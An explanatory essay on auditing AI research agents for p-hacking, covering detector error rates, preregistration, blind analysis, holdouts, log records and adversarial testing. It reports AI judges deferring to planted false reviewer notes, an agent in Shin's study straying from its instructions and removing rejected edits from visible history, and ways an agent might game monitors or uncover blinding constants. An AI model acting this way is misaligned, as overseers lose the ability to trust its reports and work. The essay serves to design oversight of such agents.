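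In another of their examples, a coin lands heads 503 times in 1,000 tosses. This supports the hypothesis that the coin is fair equally well whether someone proposes it before or after the tosses. But if Mary wins a lottery and Joe then announces that it was rigged in her favour, his claim gets much less support than if he had predicted her win, because a prediction would suggest that he knew something about how the lottery worked. An agent that explains a subgroup effect only after finding it is usually closer to Joe's position.

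Erasmus (2021), in *P-hacking*, argues from decision theory that searching may sometimes be warranted. It produces more false positives but also finds more real effects, and the balance depends on how harmful each error is. In the earlier example with two independent tests, searching added 21 percentage points to the detection rate and 4.75 to the false-positive rate. If half of the hypotheses are true, the search is worthwhile if a false positive is less than 4.4 times as harmful as a missed effect. If only a tenth are true, a false positive must be less than half as harmful as a miss. An early screen for drug side effects might meet that condition, since a follow-up study can correct a false alarm. Whoever acts on the finding still needs to know that it came from a search.

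Hullman objects more broadly to the idea that any fixed list of signs can identify good science. Copernicus's model of the solar system was simpler than its rival but at first less accurate, so the two criteria conflicted. Hullman also rejects the rule that using the same data twice invalidates a result. Validity depends on whether the calculation of uncertainty accounts for how the analyst reached the result. Once reviewers reward a sign, researchers will work to produce it. If developers penalise unexplained switches, agents might simply write more explanations.

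This is a strong argument against rejecting an analysis because a detector flagged it. It is weaker against factual checks, such as whether the agent ran the density check it cited. Hullman accepts such checks, including detecting fake citations. Hullman asks developers of other tools to specify what each signal is meant to indicate, what the reviewer should do about it and when it will fail. For a diagnostic that appears after the estimate, a developer might write that it indicates a possible post hoc reason, that the reviewer should look up when the agent wrote the command, and that the signal fails when one script produces all the output.

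### Remedies and their costs

A team can measure its detector's false-positive rate by running it on sound logs. It can produce these by giving agents a fixed rule, such as adding fixed effects if lamps and density are correlated, and keeping the runs that followed it. These controls should include the innocent patterns, so the team might hide some 999s in the data or prescribe a model that won't converge. If the true rate is about 5%, measuring it to within three percentage points takes around 200 sound logs. Agents that follow a fixed rule may leave tidier logs than agents that choose for themselves, which would make the measured rate too low.

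The threshold for acting on a flag should reflect the harm of a false accusation. If accusing someone wrongly is nine times as harmful as missing a real case, an accusation makes sense only when the probability of a fault is above 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. When a tenth of runs are faulty, a flag from the judge that Luo and colleagues tested raises the probability to just 22%. That may justify reading the log, which harms nobody, but not accusing the person who ran the agent. Raising the probability from 10% to 90% would take evidence that is 81 times as likely in a faulty run as in a sound one. A high threshold leaves many real cases unpunished, and people will disagree about whether nine is the right number.

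A second test helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two judges each had the 67% and 27% rates and their errors were independent, requiring both to flag a run would raise the share of correct flags from 22% to 41%, but the pair would catch only 45% of the faulty runs. A replay on changed data is a better second test than another reading of the same log because it uses new evidence. If a replay flagged 80% of faulty runs and 5% of sound ones, 82% of the runs flagged by both one judge and the replay would be faulty. Replays take far more resources, so a team might reserve them for flagged runs that matter.

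The second judge should not see the first judge's flag. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges the logs of agents' tasks and tools for checking the results. They added a false note that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached a verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, and on four of the five datasets, notes reporting failure did more damage than notes reporting success. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had arrived safely but still failed the run.

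Asking a judge to investigate more thoroughly may not help. The two Claude judges changed more of their correct verdicts in runs where they had investigated longer. In at least two thirds of the verdicts they wrongly changed, they had reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. Brown and colleagues added a line telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 not to defer to earlier reviews, which cut the share of correct verdicts overturned from 18% to 5%. But it also cut the share of wrong verdicts that the note led the judge to correct, from 30% to 12%. Withholding the flag entirely has a similar drawback, because the second judge loses a hint that is sometimes right.

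Human review is slow, and people can defer to a flag just as AI judges do. If 100 of 1,000 runs are at fault, the judge flags 310, and reading them at half an hour each takes 155 hours, most of them spent on sound runs. Hullman cites evidence that people rely too heavily on what an AI system shows them, especially when they lack the time or expertise to check it. Reviewers may also skip the most useful comparison, which is with the original plan. In a study of 201 published articles that Hullman cites, only 14% had a review that mentioned opening the preregistered plan. Including unflagged logs and hiding the labels, as when validating a classifier, would help here too, but would give reviewers more to read.

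Before anyone acts on a flag, the person who ran the agent should have a chance to reply to a specific allegation, such as "the agent dropped Town 17 after seeing p = 0.09". They may know that the town changed its survey that year, or that the exclusion had already been decided in an earlier session. People rationalise too, so an auditor should give most weight to evidence that others can verify, such as a dated message or a bug that anyone can reproduce. Asking the agent to defend itself adds much less, because its answer would be another justification written after the choice.

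## What should be recorded or hidden before the run?

Much of the difficulty in auditing a finished run comes from choices that nobody fixed beforehand. A team can have the agent commit to a decision rule before it sees results, hide the results until it has chosen a method, or hold out some data to test its findings.

### A plan with the branches written out

Preregistration means depositing a dated research plan before collecting or examining the data. To settle questions about method choice, the plan has to name the diagnostics, their thresholds, the method each result leads to, and the verdict rule. A promise to "adjust for confounding if necessary" isn't enough, because it allows either street lamp regression whatever the agent finds. A usable entry might look like this:

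| Item | Plan entry |
|---|---|
| Diagnostic | Correlation across the 40 towns between average lamps per kilometre and average population density |
| Threshold | 0.3 in either direction |
| Beyond the threshold | Regress safety scores on lamps with town fixed effects |
| Within the threshold | Simple regression |
| Standard errors | Clustered by town in both cases |
| Exclusions | Scores outside 0–100 only |
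| Verdict | "Supported" if the slope is positive with two-sided p < 0.05, "contradicted" if it is negative with p < 0.05, otherwise "inconclusive" |
| Failure to converge | Stop and report the error |
| Also report | The other regression, marked as not affecting the verdict |

An agent that adds fixed effects follows the plan if the correlation is 0.5 and breaks it if the correlation is 0.1, regardless of the first slope. A reader can check this without guessing at motives. The threshold is arbitrary, and a correlation of 0.29 would leave some confounding in the simple regression. A planner who is more concerned about confounding than about losing precision can require fixed effects in every case, which leaves no choice to audit.

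An agent can also write the plan as a script that calculates the correlation, compares it with 0.3 and fits the corresponding model. A program then stores the script's hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, so any later edit is detectable.

These precautions don't help if the user ran the agent five times before writing the plan. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes a template in which researchers report this history, including how many prompts and models they tried. Trying fifteen prompts is often legitimate, but the researcher may have registered the one that gave the expected pattern.

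Vaccaro's template is for experiments in which AI agents are the subjects, so it also suits an auditor who reruns an agent on changed data. The auditor, too, has many choices to make. Vaccaro simulated tests of anchoring, the tendency to be drawn towards a number just seen, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other settings. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse. An auditor who chose the prompt and the number of replays after seeing the results could make a sound agent look biased.

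### How closely people keep to plans

Human researchers often depart from their plans without mentioning it. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) examined 38 plans behind early preregistered articles in *Psychological Science*. They excluded 11, four because they couldn't tell which document was the final plan and seven because essential details were missing. Of the other 27 studies, two followed their plan completely, one disclosed every deviation, and 24 had at least one deviation that they didn't fully disclose. Undisclosed changes affected the statistical analysis in 13 studies and the exclusion criteria in 12.

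Later studies found much the same. *Preregistration of Psychology Meta Analyses* (2025) examined 100 preregistered meta-analyses. All of them deviated from their protocols, with a median of nine deviations, most of them undisclosed. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) found 134 preregistered sports science papers that stated a hypothesis. For 93 of them, the registration contained a different hypothesis or none.

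Many deviations are trivial, so these counts don't measure p-hacking. One team that Claesen and colleagues examined had recruited 81 children instead of 80. According to The Transmitter's *Null and noteworthy*, the researcher Clayson found that papers' criteria matched only 60% of what their authors had registered, and suspects that busy researchers don't bother to report small changes.

Detailed analysis plans seem to reduce p-hacking. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. They found no sign that registration alone reduced p-hacking, but trials registered with a detailed analysis plan showed less p-hacking around the 5% threshold. Only 44 of the 83 preregistered articles had such a plan. Researchers who volunteer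 a detailed plan may be more careful to begin with, and Brodeur and colleagues warn that the benefit might disappear if journals made plans compulsory. In a study of 300 psychology papers, van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, found that more comprehensive templates generally led to plans that another researcher could carry out.

*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* points out that a strict plan can lock researchers into a faulty method. But if a plan permits any deviation that seems to improve the analysis, nobody can calculate the false-positive rate, because nobody can list the deviations that other data would have prompted. A reasonable compromise is to allow deviations but have the agent record the reason for each one and run the planned analysis as well.

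### Hiding the answer, as physicists do

A plan can't anticipate every oddity in the data. Blind analysis lets the analyst look at the data and adapt the method, but hides the answer until the method is final. Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* describes an early example from the 1930s. The physicist Dunnington was measuring the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass, and his result depended on an angle in the apparatus. He had his machinist pick an angle near 340 degrees, and measured it accurately only when he was ready to publish.

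Physicists now use several versions. In a search for a rare particle decay, they hide all the events in the region where the decay would show up until they have fixed the selection criteria and estimated the background. When measuring a quantity, they can have the software display a disguised value:

displayed value = s × true value + C,

where C is a hidden random constant and s is a hidden choice of 1 or −1. The KTeV experiment measured a small quantity in the decay of kaons this way and removed the disguise only a week before announcing the result. The random sign kept the team from knowing whether a change in the analysis raised or lowered the answer. At the BABAR experiment, a plot could have given the answer away, so physicists disguised the plotted data and judged the fit by its residuals, the gaps between the data and the fitted curve.

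The physicist Luis Alvarez proposed blinding to a group that claimed to have found free quarks after several corrections to its data. According to *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016), the group published no further results on free quarks.

### A tool that hides estimates from an agent

The same disguise works for the street lamp regressions if a program applies it to the data before the agent sees them. The program replaces each safety score y with

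y′ = s × y + c × lamps,

and keeps s and c secret. Adding c × lamps to the scores raises the slope on lamps by exactly c and leaves the residuals unchanged, because the fitted line absorbs the addition. This is true with or without fixed effects. With s = −1 and c = 3.4, the simple slope of −1.2 appears as 4.6 and the fixed-effects slope of +0.9 appears as 2.5. The agent learns that the methods differ by 2.1, but not which gives the higher slope or whether either is positive. It still gets correct standard errors and residuals (apart from their sign), and the correlation between lamps and density. The printed p-values refer to the disguised slope and can be ignored.

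When the agent submits its final script, the program saves it with a timestamp, runs it once on the real scores and releases the estimate. The agent then can't have chosen its method based on the sign or significance of the estimate, even by glancing at a scatter plot.

This disguise works only for linear regressions that include the lamp variable untransformed, so it fails if the agent takes logarithms. An agent with the true scores of a few towns could work out s and c, so the program must block access to the original file and the internet. The program cannot hide a published result that the model has memorised, or stop the agent from favouring a method because such methods usually give the desired answer.

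Shuffling the outcome variable is a simpler alternative. *Analysis Blinding as a Potential Means to Foster a Productive Collaboration* (Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen, 2025) recommends that a data manager do the shuffling and give the altered data to a separate analyst. In the street lamp example, the manager could move each town's eight scores as a block to another town. The analyst can still see missing values, skewed distributions and outliers, but any apparent effect of lamps within towns is mostly chance. Shuffling also breaks the link between safety and population density, so the analyst can't check whether crowded towns feel less safe.

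Experimental evidence suggests that blinding helps analysts stick to their plans. In *Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project* (2023), 61 teams preregistered an analysis of religion and well-being, while 59 blinded teams developed theirs on altered data. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Many-Analysts Approach to the Relation Between Religiosity and Well-being* gives the estimated chance of deviating from the plan as 38% with preregistration and 20% with blinding. Both methods took about the same amount of time. The blinded teams had seen the quirks of the data before committing to a plan, so their plans probably needed fewer changes. The experiment didn't test whether their answers were more accurate.

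### What blinding costs

An absurd estimate is often the first sign of a bug, and an agent that can't see the estimate loses that clue. If the street lamp file records missing scores as 999, the agent might never notice, since the disguised scores have no natural range. Several precautions help:

- The program checks the range of the original scores before disguising them.
- The agent tests its code on simulated data with a known effect.
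- The program raises an alarm if the true slope exceeds, say, 50 points in either direction, without revealing which.

But seeing the answer encourages people to look harder for errors when they dislike the result, which Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen call biased debugging. The alarm avoids this because it treats results in both directions alike.

Teams will still find some bugs only after they see the real results. *A test of the diffusion model explanation for the worst performance rule* describes a psychology study that combined preregistration with blinding. The analyst departed slightly from the plan to resolve an inconsistency while still blind, so this change can't have depended on the result. After the team revealed the real data, they found a typo in the code for two analyses and corrected it. They argue that the analyses remain confirmatory because there was only one way to correct the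 typo. Readers could check such an argument more easily if teams reported the estimates from before and after the correction.

*Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* describes an unwritten rule among physicists that you should change nothing after unblinding unless people would think you stupid not to. Its example of an exception is a dark matter search in which every candidate event occurred at midnight between the first Saturday and Sunday of the month.

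Blinding is also hard to combine with open-ended exploration. Roodman notes that physicists looking for an unknown particle don't know which region to hide, though such searches may be the most vulnerable to bias. An agent asked to "find something interesting" poses the same problem.

### Keeping some data back

For exploration, a team can let the agent see everything in one part of the data and test its finding on the rest, called the holdout. The test shows how well the chosen method does on data that played no part in the choice, but it doesn't prevent outcome-dependent choices.

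Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, tried this at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The task was to combine 23 individual forecasts of economic growth in the euro area into one. A simple average is known to be hard to beat. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, worked with four files: written instructions, a script it could edit, a scoring program it wasn't allowed to change, and a log. It repeatedly edited the script, ran the scoring program, recorded the result, and kept the edit only if the forecast error fell.

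Shin ran three separate searches totalling 661 attempts. The log lists 149 as kept, 504 as discarded and eight as crashed. Shin assembled the holdout data only after the searches ended, then scored each final rule on them. These data cover 2017 to 2025. The table gives each rule's typical error divided by that of the simple average, so a figure below 1 is an improvement.

| | Attempts | Search data (to 2016) | Holdout (2017–2025) | Holdout without 2020 |
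|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 232 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| Run 2 | 228 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| Run 3 | 201 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

On the later data, the rules from Runs 1 and 2 still beat the simple average, but the rule from Run 3 did worse than it. A reader could not have predicted this from the search scores, where Run 3 had looked better than Run 1. Runs 1 and 2 kept just under 40% of their original advantage, though Run 1 kept nearly all of it without the pandemic year.

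The two successes could still be luck, since there are only 36 quarters of later data. Their one-sided p-values are 0.18 and 0.13, and Shin advises treating these as descriptive. The model may also have learned about growth after 2016 during training, so it may already know the held-out data even if the agent's files don't contain them.

The log, unlike the final score alone, also showed that the agent strayed from its task. The instructions told it to tune one method and not to combine it with others, but they also encouraged "more radical approaches" if it ran out of ideas. Run 2 ended with a different method altogether, which ranked the forecasters and corrected for recent bias.

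Holdouts reduce statistical power, which is a problem when data are scarce. Setting aside 20 of the 40 towns and testing only on those would increase the standard error by a factor of about 1.4. A true effect that would typically give z = 2.2 (p = 0.03) on all the towns would typically give about z = 1.6 (p = 0.12) on the holdout. The team also has to set aside whole towns, not single years. It can use the holdout only once, because if the agent sees a disappointing result and tries again, the holdout has become part of the search. Physicists apply the same principle to early data used to design an analysis. According to *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020), a fully blind analysis must leave those data out of its final result.

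### What the log must keep

Whichever arrangement a team uses, a later reader needs enough of the record to check that the agent followed it.

| Record | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Code for every specification run, with a hash of the data file | To count the alternatives and recompute any of them |
| Every result, with the time it appeared | To establish what the agent had seen before each choice |
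| Failed and interrupted runs | To distinguish a method that crashed from one the agent rejected |
| Every version of the plan, with the final one marked | To tell whether a rule came before or after the results |
| Exact model version, date of access, settings, and limits on tokens and retries | To replay the agent |
| All instructions, word for word | To see what the agent was told to find or avoid |
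| Earlier sessions and trial prompts | To detect selection that happened outside the run |
| What the program hid and when it released it | To confirm that the agent was blind when it chose |

Vaccaro points out that a general name such as "GPT-4" isn't enough for a replay, because providers can change a model's behaviour without renaming it. The instructions can be difficult to collect because, as Kirgis and colleagues note, the task, the agent's software and the model's provider may each supply some of them. For logs that contain private data or trade secrets, they suggest removing identifying details and giving independent evaluators restricted access.

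The agent should not be the only one keeping the record. In Shin's study, the agent had instructions to log each attempt before deciding whether to keep it, so an interruption wouldn't erase a failure. But the agent wrote those entries itself, and it undid rejected edits with a command that removes them from the visible project history. The public archive contains the logs and final code, but not the full history. It would be safer for the scoring program to write each entry and save a copy of the script somewhere the agent can't edit.

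### Looking first for ways to be wrong

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) proposes changing the agent's assignment instead, so that it looks for ways a claim could fail before it builds a case for it. Researchers could once say that such checks took too much time, but an agent can run them almost as quickly as the original analysis. Fa and Culjak want every claim to come with the best attempt to refute it, and they want reviewers to use agents to attack submitted papers.

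In one demonstration, two agents analyzed the same American health survey. One had to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no correlation. The first reported a drop of 0.045 points on a depression scale for each additional 10 units of vitamin D (p = 0.0006). The second reported practically no change (p = 0.855). The results conflict less than they seem to, because the second agent's 95% confidence interval, converted to the same units, runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent got its null result partly by producing a less precise estimate.

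The demonstration also points to a problem with the proposal, because an agent told to refute a claim has a preferred answer too and can search for the one specification in which the effect disappears. The team should therefore list the checks, and what would count as failing them, before the agent sees the main estimate. In the street lamp example, one check could test whether next year's lamps predict this year's safety scores, which would suggest that something other than lighting affects the scores. Another could repeat the analysis with each town left out in turn. The plan also has to allow for false alarms, because the more checks the agent runs, the more likely a sound claim is to fail one by chance.

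POPPER, a system by Huang and colleagues that Fa and Culjak describe, handles repeated testing more formally. Its agents design a series of tests that the hypothesis could fail, and they convert each test's p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when there is no effect. The system can then multiply the e-values to combine the evidence. If there is no effect and each test is valid given the earlier ones, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The agents can therefore decide after each result whether to run another test without invalidating the conclusion, provided they include every result in the product.

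POPPER works only with existing databases, and Fa and Culjak insist that further analysis of the same data can't replace an experiment. If something unmeasured makes towns both better lit and safer, every specification may give the same wrong answer. A town council could learn more by installing new lamps in randomly chosen streets.
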